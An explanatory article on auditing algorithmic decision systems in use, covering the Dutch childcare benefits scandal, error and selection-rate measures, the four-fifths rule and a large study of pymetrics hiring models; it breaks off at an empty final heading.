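# Algorithmic auditing of decision systems in use: how it finds discrimination and error, and what it can change

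## Decision systems in use and how they harm people

In an algorithmic audit, an auditor uses evidence to check a decision system against a stated standard and reports the findings to someone who can act on them. A decision system is software, together with the people and rules around it, that scores, ranks or selects individuals for a consequential outcome such as a job interview or a benefit payment. The definition includes people and rules because the software seldom determines an outcome alone. People choose its data and set the cut-off, and in many systems someone is also supposed to look at the result before it takes effect.

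Decision systems are now common. Employers use them to screen CVs and rank applicants, and welfare agencies use them to select claims for fraud checks. Hospitals and health insurers score patients to decide who gets extra care. Police forces match faces against photo databases, and some try to forecast where crime will happen. Often one company, the vendor, builds and sells the software, and another organisation, the deployer, uses it on people. Deployers do not always tell those people, which is one reason reliable figures on the systems' use are hard to find.

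### From an application to a decision

The Dutch childcare benefit is a useful system to follow from end to end because investigators later examined it in detail and published their findings. Toeslagen, the benefits branch of the Dutch tax authority, pays working parents part of their childcare costs. It pays in advance, before fully checking the application, and claims back any excess later. From 2013 it used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications its staff should look at. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reconstructed the model's workings in its 2020 report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

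When a mother applied in 2017, for example, the model took values for a few dozen indicators from her application, including the distance between her home and the childcare. A scorecard assigned points to each indicator, and the points added up to a risk score between 0 and 1. A higher score meant that her application more closely resembled those that had turned out to be incorrect.

The points came from training. Toeslagen supplied the model with past applications, each labelled "correct" or "incorrect". A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. The training procedure searches for points that give the incorrect applications high totals and the correct ones low totals. If incorrect applications had more often involved a long trip to the childcare, distance would earn points. The procedure uses any pattern in the examples, whether or not there is a reason for it, so a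 badly chosen label makes the resulting scores unreliable. Toeslagen kept adding examples and retraining the model, which added some indicators and removed others.

A score leads to a decision only once someone sets a rule for acting on it. Toeslagen stated that its staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 by hand, and then the highest-scoring ones below that threshold. An employee instead described a monthly check of the 100 highest-scoring applications. A fixed threshold produces few checks in a month of careful applications, whereas a fixed quota produces 100 checks however low the scores are, so the cutoff depends on how many staff are available.

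If the mother's score was below the line, the software turned her draft decision into a formal one. If it was above, a caseworker opened the file. The caseworker knew only that the system had selected the case, not which indicators had produced the score. The caseworker could hold back the decision, which delayed payment, and would usually ask the mother for documents. Once the caseworker was satisfied, Toeslagen paid her what she was due, including arrears. The director of Toeslagen said the aim was to catch mistakes early and spare parents a large repayment at the end of the year. But a high score could leave a parent without the money for weeks even when nothing was wrong with the application.

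### Correct and wrong decisions

An invented example shows how such a system can be right or wrong. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 benefit claims, 100 of which are incorrect, and its model flags 150 for a check.

| | Claim is really incorrect | Claim is really correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 60 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 150 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 850 |
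| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the system flagged the claim. In a hiring system the positive outcome may be the one that everybody wants.

Several rates follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of claims that are really incorrect: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
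- The false negative rate is the share of incorrect claims that the system misses: 40 of 100, or 40%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged claims that are in fact correct: 90 of 150, or 60%.

The 90 families flagged by mistake are only one in ten of the honest claimants, but they are most of the families flagged. An agency could truthfully cite the first figure in the system's defense, and a critic could truthfully cite the second against it. The figures differ so much because correct claims outnumber incorrect ones by nine to one, so even a small share of the correct claims can be more families than a large share of the incorrect ones. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The system is right about 870 claims in 1,000, or 87%, while a system that never flagged anybody would be right about 90%.

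Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. If the agency raises it until the model flags only 50 claims, 35 of them incorrect, false positives drop from 90 to 15, but the number of incorrect claims the model misses rises from 40 to 65. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to a flagged person. A false positive is tolerable if it leads to a phone call, but not if it stops a payment.

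In practice an agency can rarely fill in the whole table. It learns something about the top row by investigating the claims it flags, but it can't estimate how the 850 unflagged claims divide into 40 missed and 810 correct until somebody checks a random sample of them.

### Error and discrimination

The table records error, the harm that occurs when a system is wrong about a person. Discrimination is a different harm, which occurs when the burden falls disproportionately on a protected group. People in a protected group share a trait that the law forbids as a basis for discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability.

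A system can do one without the other. If the 90 false positives fall evenly across the population, the system harms 90 families and discriminates against none. Conversely, an agency that checked only foreigners' claims might find a real mistake in every file it opened, and it would still discriminate, because identical mistakes by citizens would go unnoticed. Often the two overlap. Suppose 300 of the 900 correct claims come from a minority, and 60 of the 90 false positives are among them. Honest minority claimants then face a false positive rate of 20%, and everyone else a rate of 5%. (Other comparisons between groups are possible, and they can conflict with this one.)

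US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means applying a rule that appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group more than others, without an adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which a company required a school diploma and test scores that it could not show were related to performance in the jobs concerned. US agencies later adopted the four-fifths rule as a rough warning sign of disparate impact in hiring.

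European law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Netherlands' human rights institute, explains the test in *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*. An organisation can defend a neutral criterion with unequal effects if the criterion serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for it, and does not harm the individual too much. The complainant only has to present facts, such as statistics, that raise a suspicion of discrimination, and the organisation must then rebut it. This lighter burden greatly helps people selected by software. According to the institute, parents could not tell from Toeslagen's letters what had triggered a check, and even those who obtained their file usually could not find out.

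Deleting race and sex from the data prevents the crudest disparate treatment but does little about disparate impact, because other data can act as proxies, which are facts that correlate with a protected trait and so partly stand in for it. Suppose 60% of applicants with a migration background live in certain postcodes, compared with 20% of other applicants. A model that adds points for those postcodes will add them for people with a migration background three times as often, even though the data contain no field for origin. A model with dozens of indicators can pick up many weak correlations of this sort at once, and none of them needs to look suspicious by itself. A proxy may also be a useful predictor. If the postcode really is associated with mistakes in applications, the legal question is whether that justifies the unequal burden.

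### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

One indicator in the Dutch model recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and not being Dutch raised the risk score, which is plainly disparate treatment. The director of Toeslagen told the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that this was never enough to produce a high score without other indicators. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016 because Toeslagen had kept no record of earlier training. The model stopped using it in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict mistakes.

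Nationality has some bearing on eligibility for the benefit, because a foreigner must live in the country lawfully to receive it. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, only the cruder one for nationality. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled the practice unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory. It raised the same objections to the use of nationality in investigations of organised fraud, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

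In 2022 the College voor de Rechten van de Mens published a comparison of everyone who had received the benefit in 2014 and 2018. It counted people as of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, a second nationality or a recent date of migration. In 2014 the model selected 2.69% of recipients of foreign origin, about eight times the rate for those of Dutch origin (0.33%).

None of the scorecards that the regulator obtained had an indicator for a second nationality, and the tax authority said the model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport simply as Dutch. Yet the institute found that in 2018 the model selected 0.60% of recipients with dual nationality and 0.20% of those without. Proxies for nationality could produce this gap, but so could a real difference in how often people made mistakes, and the institute did not investigate causes. Its rough analysis found that sex,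 number of children and type of childcare did not account for the gap across all kinds of checks.

The model was only part of the scandal. It was one of four selection routes that the institute examined, and most checks came from elsewhere. Across all four, Toeslagen checked 21.38% of recipients of foreign origin in 2014 and 11.03% of the rest. The widest relative gap was in the work of CAF, which reached 1.05% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.07% of those of Dutch origin. CAF was a team of officials who investigated suspected organised fraud, often through childcare providers, and some of them had asked for lists of applicants by nationality.

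Much of the damage came from what officials did after a selection. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes parents who were asked for more evidence but got no answer when they asked which information was wrong or missing. Toeslagen stopped benefits and reclaimed large sums, and until October 2019 the highest Dutch administrative court accepted this strict recovery policy as lawful.

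A second, simpler rule, which involved no machine learning, made the debts harder to pay off. Parents whom Toeslagen labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence could not get a repayment plan suited to their income, and had to repay everything within 24 months. The law required Toeslagen to prove intent or gross negligence, but for years it applied the label automatically to debts above a certain amount. Some 25,000 to 35,000 debtors received the label between 2012 and 2019. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens cites an estimate, from a later sample, that the label was unjustified in 94% of cases, which is the false discovery rate in the terms of the table above.

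Families fell into debt, couples divorced and some parents lost custody of their children. The scandal became public in 2018, and in 2020 the government decided to pay compensation. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400.

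That total is in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on seven insiders and internal documents. The insiders said that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, because Toeslagen had written to them before it stopped their benefits. State secretary Sandra Palmen called this incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that mailing records prove only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how the parent replied. She declined to reassess the files, so the disagreement is unlikely to be settled soon. It is safest to read 43,753 as the number of parents whom the state has recognised as victims.

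Palmen's letter lists five criteria for deciding that officials were biased against a parent, including stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case and cutting it for the slightest irregularity. None requires the model to have selected the parent, so the figure is not a count of an algorithm's victims either.

The regulator learned the facts slowly. In April 2017 it received a tip about the use of nationality. That July the tax authority assured it in writing that nationality was not used to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that this assurance had not been entirely complete. The same month the regulator's inspectors visited the office, questioned staff, examined its systems and demanded documents. The papers they obtained included the scorecards, which had a separate line for nationality.

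## What counts as an audit

The Dutch regulator's investigation of Toeslagen had all five parts of an audit. Its object was the use of applicants' nationality, and its standard was data protection law. The evidence was scorecards, other documents and answers from staff. The regulator was independent of the tax authority, and it could act on its own findings by imposing a fine.

Published definitions of an audit largely overlap. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, done to hold someone accountable. They therefore exclude papers that discuss fairness in the abstract or test a hypothetical model the researchers trained themselves. In *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) add the practical condition that the auditor must be able to observe some relationship between a system's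 inputs and outputs.

The auditor has to state the standard, whether it is as loose as a company's published principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule. A report that a model flags 12% of one group and 9% of another only describes the model until somebody decides what gap is acceptable. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper by four UK regulators, similarly argues that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can provide advice but not assurance. A standard can also be too narrow. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), on software for interpreting DNA evidence, warns that an inadequate audit can lend credibility to a bad system.

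### Where the word comes from

"Audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces it from the oral examinations of Roman courts to the checking of written accounts. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements.

The other precursor is paired testing. Two testers, matched as closely as possible except for race, apply for the same flat or job, and researchers compare how landlords or employers treat them. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) dates such work to the 1940s and 1950s, when US civic groups had no civil rights statutes to invoke and used the results to persuade. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large in-person tests, which revealed widespread discrimination against Black tenants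 and home buyers and influenced federal policy. Later researchers sent written applications instead of testers. In a well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with invented CVs, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

Financial auditors mainly give investors confidence in a company's accounts, whereas the civil rights testers wanted to expose wrongdoing. This difference helps explain a current disagreement about what counts as an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) follows the financial model and excludes investigations by outsiders who lack adequate access to the system, but Birhane and colleagues include them. The housing tests favour the broader view, because the testers produced evidence good enough to influence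 policy without ever seeing a landlord's files.

### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, an organisation checks its own system. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) wrote an early and influential guide to doing this, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they wanted companies to find problems before release, when outsiders could not yet test the product. Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished versions of a model, and they can advise management to cancel it. But they share an interest with the people they are checking, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an audit turns into reputation management. A first-party auditor can credibly tell management which problems the team looked for and found, but the public has much less reason to rely on a clean result. Under Birhane and colleagues' definition, an internal check counts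 as an audit only if the auditors are adequately separate from the developers or follow a process distinct from the engineering work.

In a second-party audit, the organisation hires a contractor to do the audit. Contractors bring outside expertise and can see confidential material, but the client usually influences the scope and may control publication. Contractors can credibly report what they found in the material they received, within the agreed scope. Lam and colleagues, who work for an audit company, would consider a paid auditor independent given rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in finance.

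Third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists, academics and campaign groups, have no contract with the organisation they audit, so they can credibly claim to have chosen their own questions without a client to please. But unless they have legal powers, they often have to work from outputs alone. They may be able to show that a system treats two groups differently but not explain why, and if they find no problem, it may be because they could not see enough.

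Independence also varies within these groups. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scale for audits of AI agents that would suit decision systems too. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by another team in the same reporting line, then by a separate organisation that the audited party pays. In the top grade, someone other than the audited party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. A newspaper would not reach the top grade because it has no such rights.

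Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, made the first broad survey of the people doing this work. They identified 438 individuals and 189 organisations, received 152 survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, and most respondents were in the US. No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, compared with 58% of second-party auditors (contractors) and 50% of third-party auditors (outsiders). These percentages are rough because each group had only 11 to 16 members, but contractors surprisingly reported the problem about as often as outsiders did.

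The same survey found that little of the work reached the public. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, and only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. The survey was conducted before the first laws requiring such audits took effect, so it is best read as describing the field at an early stage.

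### From scoping to follow-up

Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit into scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. An audit of a system in use follows similar steps, with more attention to data, the choice of measures and what happens after the audit. The invented benefits agency from earlier can serve as an example.

During scoping, the auditor defines the audit's question by deciding which system to examine, over what period, for which groups and against what standard. At the agency, the question might be whether checks for incorrect claims place an unjustified burden on honest claimants from a minority. Scoping also determines how deep the audit should go. Raji and colleagues compare two imaginary products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens families for child abuse. The screening tool calls for a deeper audit because an error can separate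 a family or leave a child in danger, whereas an error in the booth disappoints a customer.

Next the auditor maps the process from application to payment, recording who supplies the data, who chose the threshold, what the caseworker sees and who can overrule the result. Written specifications seldom cover all of this, so Raji and colleagues recommend interviews. They also borrow a method from safety engineering, failure modes and effects analysis, in which the team lists how each step could go wrong and ranks the failures by likelihood and severity. An outside auditor's map will have gaps. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the social network's partly published code, lists questions that could not be answered without the company's engineers or undisclosed settings.

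Obtaining data is often the slowest stage. The agency's auditor needs the claims, the scores, the caseworkers' findings and some record of who belongs to which group. The auditor also needs results from checks on a random sample of unflagged claims, but the agency may never have carried out those checks. Missing records limit what anyone can conclude, as the gaps in Toeslagen's training records showed.

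The auditor should choose the measures before seeing the results. The agency's model looks far better when judged by its false positive rate than by its false discovery rate, so someone who chose afterwards could pick whichever figure suited them. The auditor also needs to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues raise this question but do not answer it, noting that safety engineers usually set a level below which they tolerate a risk.

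Testing is then fairly mechanical. At the agency, the auditor would find that the model flags honest minority claimants four times as often as other honest claimants. The auditor might also submit pairs of claims that differ in a single field, as in paired testing, or look for unusual cases that make the model fail.

A useful report states the finding and its limits: the version of the system, the period, the data, the standard used and anything the auditor could not examine. It should go to someone with the authority to change the system, perhaps the agency's director.

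Follow-up turns the findings into a plan, with someone responsible for each repair and a date for checking it. Raji and colleagues want auditors and engineers to draw up this plan together, and they accept that abandoning the product may be the right decision. In practice this stage is weak. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the organisation did not make, and 28 of 43 said the audited organisation had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

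### Model, tool or whole process

An auditor can examine a model by itself, the tool that a vendor builds around it, or the whole process, including the people who act on its output. This choice can change what the audit finds. Suppose the agency retrains its model, which now flags 10% of honest claimants in both groups: 30 of 300 in the minority and 60 of 600 among the rest. An auditor who looked only at the model would find no gap in false positive rates. Caseworkers then review the files and stop payments to 15 of the 30 minority families and 12 of the 60 others. An auditor who examined the whole process would find that 5% of honest minority claimants lose their payments, compared with 2% of other honest claimants.

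The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, found that Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommended for public safety. The ACLU replied that it had used the default setting, 80%. In effect, they disagreed about whether to test the product with its recommended settings or its default ones. Vecchione and colleagues argue that auditors should test actual conditions of use, and they note that police departments have run sketches and photos of celebrity lookalikes through such software. The ACLU's setting was therefore reasonable, though its test could not establish how any particular police force used the product.

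Many auditors nevertheless examine only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. It also describes an audit of melanoma classification software that measured the model's performance and presented the results as findings about the system. A narrow audit is cheaper and often worthwhile, provided the auditor makes claims only about the part examined. In the Dutch scandal, an audit of the risk model alone would have missed most of the checks on parents and the rule that denied many of them an affordable repayment plan.

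An audit may be too narrow even if it covers one organisation's whole process. Rahman and colleagues interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had struggled to use records from one institution at another. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, and the failure was in the connection between them. Separate audits could have found no fault with either institution, even though the person still went without the service.

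### Neighbouring activities

Developers usually evaluate a model before release by running it on a benchmark or on past data held back from training. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that performance on those examples may not carry over to use because the population changes, people adapt to the system and deployers find new uses for it. An audit can also take place before release, as Raji and colleagues intended, so timing alone does not distinguish it from an evaluation. An auditor has to connect the test results to a standard for a particular use and report to someone accountable for that use.

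An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit. A team asks who a planned system might harm and how, and typically produces a list of risks ranked by priority. Lam and colleagues say an audit, by contrast, should end in a determination, such as whether the system meets a requirement. An assessment can help an auditor decide what to test, but it doesn't show that the system meets a requirement.

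Certification can follow an audit. Where suitable standards exist, an approved auditor could certify that an organisation's use of a system is likely to meet them. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cautions that a certificate would not normally guarantee compliance with the law and covers only specific uses.

Routine monitoring is harder to separate from auditing, and Vadlamani and colleagues propose making the two more alike by treating an audit of a system in use as a continuing statistical problem. The auditor first turns a requirement into a measurable limit, such as a maximum gap of five percentage points between two groups' false positive rates. As new decisions arrive, the auditor estimates the gap and the risk that the true gap exceeds the limit, allowing for noisy and incomplete data. If the risk becomes too high, someone corrects the system and the checking continues. This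 would catch problems that a single audit misses, but it depends on knowing which decisions were wrong, and that information may arrive late or never. A dashboard that only the operators watch is monitoring, but it becomes part of an audit when someone with some independence compares the readings with a stated limit and reports a breach to a person who can act.

Journalists usually call their work an investigation, and much of it is not auditing. Interviews with families who lost their benefits may reveal serious harm without measuring how the system treats claimants in general. But journalists sometimes test a system methodically. ProPublica, a US news organisation, compared a tool's predictions of reoffending with what defendants did over two years, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum uses that work as an example of an audit.

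### Hard cases

Suppose a welfare department publishes its own fairness analysis. This is a first-party audit if analysts outside the development team tested a named system against a stated standard and reported to someone who could change the system. If the developers only calculated some rates and wrote a reassuring summary, it is an evaluation. Publication makes the analysis more credible because outsiders can criticise the method, but the department is still assessing its own system, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the calculation without the underlying data.

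Pymetrics, a company that sold software for screening job candidates, hired two academics, Wilson and Mislove, to audit the software. They examined its code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data, then published their methods and results in a peer-reviewed paper. This was a real audit and unusually open, but the company funded it and several of its employees co-authored the paper. In an open letter, many researchers objected to the company marketing it as a "third-party audit". They were right about the label, because academics under contract to a vendor are second-party auditors even if they publish in a peer-reviewed venue.

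Reporters who obtain a city's fraud model through a public records request are third-party auditors because they have no contract, but having the model lets them test far more than most outsiders can. If they run realistic cases through the model, compare the results with a stated standard and present the findings to the city, they have audited the model. To draw conclusions about the whole process, they would also need to find out what caseworkers did with the scores.

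The remaining case is the unpublished report. Lam and colleagues require at least partial publication for the kind of audit they propose, because its purpose is to reassure the public. That seems too strict as a general rule. In 2018 it emerged that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. So a private report can have an effect if it reaches somebody with the power to act, rather than staying with a legal department. But a secret report is a poor basis for public claims. HireVue, another seller of candidate-screening software, commissioned an audit and put the final report behind a nondisclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Such disputes are hard to settle when people who have read the report cannot freely quote it.

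## Comparing selection rates between groups

The simplest check for discrimination is to compare how often each group gets the outcome people want. An auditor needs to know only each person's group and outcome, not whether any single decision was right. US regulators developed the usual version in the 1970s for job applicants.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive a given outcome. The impact ratio divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

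selection rate = people selected ÷ people considered

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of an employer that selects 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 67 ÷ 90, or 0.74. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, a measured disadvantage in selection for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. This employer would have had to select at least 72% of its Black applicants to reach 0.8.

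Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 0.8 threshold to Californian guidance from 1972 and found no official reason for it. According to one account of the drafting, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The drafters would have preferred a statistical test, but they did not think the officials enforcing the guidance could run one. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, faced an estimated 80,000 investigations a year at the time and used the rule to help decide which employers to look at first. If a hiring test had no adverse impact, the agencies did not ask the employer to prove that the test was valid.

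The result depends heavily on which outcome the auditor counts. In 2014, the Dutch childcare benefits model selected 2.69% of recipients of foreign origin and 0.33% of those of Dutch origin for a check. If an auditor instead counted the recipients who were not selected, the rates would be 97.31% and 99.67%, the impact ratio would be 0.98, and the model would easily pass the four-fifths rule. When a system selects a small share of people for a burden, the auditor should therefore compare selection rates, because the ratio of non-selection rates will be close to 1 almost regardless of whom the system selects.

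### Allowing for chance

A ratio of selection rates does not reflect how many people it is based on. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the second had ten of each. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men.

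The usual remedy is a pooled two-sample z-test. The auditor starts by supposing that both groups had the same chance of selection, and estimates that chance by pooling them. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, the pooled rate is

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

Even with equal chances, the two observed rates would differ somewhat through luck. The test divides the observed gap by the typical size of such a lucky gap:

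z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is 1.96 or more, because luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in 20. In our imaginary example, z is about 1.6 at the larger firm and 0.5 at the smaller one. The evidence is stronger at the larger firm, as Raghavan and Kim argue, but even 200 applicants are too few to make the gap statistically significant.

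The ratio measures the size of a disparity, and z measures how difficult it is to explain by chance. A large gap can be luck when there are very few applicants, and a trivial gap will be statistically significant when there are a million, so auditors often require both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. The z-test is an approximation that becomes unreliable with small numbers. Courts also accept Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly.

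### How totals can mislead

Suppose one vendor's software screens applicants for two jobs.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job A** | 200 of 400 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| **Job B** | 50 of 100 (50%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.10 |
| **Both jobs** | 250 of 500 (50%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.02 |

In job A, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. The pooled selection rate is 235 of 500, or 47%, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of √[0.47 × 0.53 × (1/400 + 1/100)], or about 0.056. The observed gap is 0.15, so z is about 2.7. Job A fails both tests. In job B, white applicants do slightly worse, but their impact ratio is 0.91 and z is 0.9, so there is little to investigate.

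An auditor who saw only the totals in the bottom row would find nothing wrong. If Black applicants had passed at the same rate as white applicants, 15 more of them would have passed for job A and 20 fewer for job B, so in the totals their advantage in job B outweighs their disadvantage in job A. But the higher pass rate for job B does not help the Black applicants who were turned down for job A.

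Combining results across jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose job C passes 60% of applicants from each group and job D passes 20%. If 400 white and 100 Black applicants try for job C, and the numbers are reversed for job D, the overall pass rates are 52% and 28%. The ratio is 0.54, although the software passes both groups at the same rate in each job. The disparity arises because Black applicants applied more often for the job that is harder to get. The reason they did may be worth investigating, but it is unlikely to be the screening software.

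So the auditor should calculate the ratio separately for each pool of people who competed with one another, which in hiring usually means the applicants for one position. The US guidelines also use job-by-job comparisons. A vendor with hundreds of clients has an obvious reason to prefer a single ratio for all of them combined, and until recently outsiders had no data to check what that ratio concealed.

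### Four million applications to one vendor

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained such data from pymetrics, which had earlier hired Wilson and Mislove to audit its software. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information before publication but could not veto the findings.

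Applicants to these employers played up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. With about 2,400 applications per position, the researchers assume that a person seldom looked at the ones the model did not recommend.

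Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the rate for white applicants. The dataset is large enough that chance cannot explain this gap, but the ratio is above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

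Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They could test 772 positions for Black applicants, and 136 of these (17.6%) had both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap.

Some of those 136 could be flukes. If an auditor tests 1,000 positions with no real disparity, about 50 will look significant at the 5% level by luck, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Each test has a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises along the list. With five tests and a 5% target, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The third is the last to fall within its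 limit, so the first three count as significant. The fourth does not, though it would pass an ordinary 5% test. The correction aims to keep the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged results that are flukes, to 5%.

After the correction, 82 of the 772 positions tested (10.6%) still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The figures were 5.3% for Asian, 0.8% for Hispanic and 0.5% for white applicants. The researchers suggest that the uncorrected counts may matter just as much in law, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate. That is reasonable if the regulator already had grounds to look at an employer, but it needs the correction if it picks the worst results from all 772 positions.

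The affected positions were popular. They received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers on Stanford HAI's site, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but it is the share of applications. If the models had recommended everyone at the rate of the most selected group in each affected position, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

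Even averaging the ratios within broad occupations, such as management or sales, hid most of this adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8, with 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures are based on ten positions or fewer. Very few positions showed adverse impact by sex alone. But when the researchers combined race and sex, 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase comes from the method, because comparing more groups tends to widen the gap between the highest rate and the others.

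Pymetrics had tried to prevent this by removing adverse impact from every model before release, and Wilson and Mislove's team had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were built under that constraint. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why some models failed anyway. One plausible reason is that the applicants for a position differed from the people in the data that pymetrics used to test the model. Raghavan and Kim warn more generally against treating equal selection rates as a target during development, partly because developers can game it. A vendor that has tuned a model to pass needs to at least recalculate the ratio on real applicants.

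### Missing data and other limits

Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, since employers could decide whether pymetrics asked and applicants could decline to answer. Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess the race of the others. They expect their counts to be too low, because they could not test many positions or count many affected applicants. They are probably right about the number of people, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who state their race may differ from those who do not.

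The researchers also did not know whom the employers finally hired, how well the scores predicted performance at work or how good the applicants were. Some clients sorted applicants into several tiers instead of using a simple yes or no. The 10.6% comes from one vendor, pymetrics, whose product relies on games, unlike most hiring software, so it is not an estimate for hiring software in general.

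US law may not apply to many of the positions. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave no country, while the most common city in the data was London. The four-fifths rule can still serve as a common standard for all 1,746 positions, but the 82 that failed it should not all be counted as potential cases under US law.

### Rejected by every model

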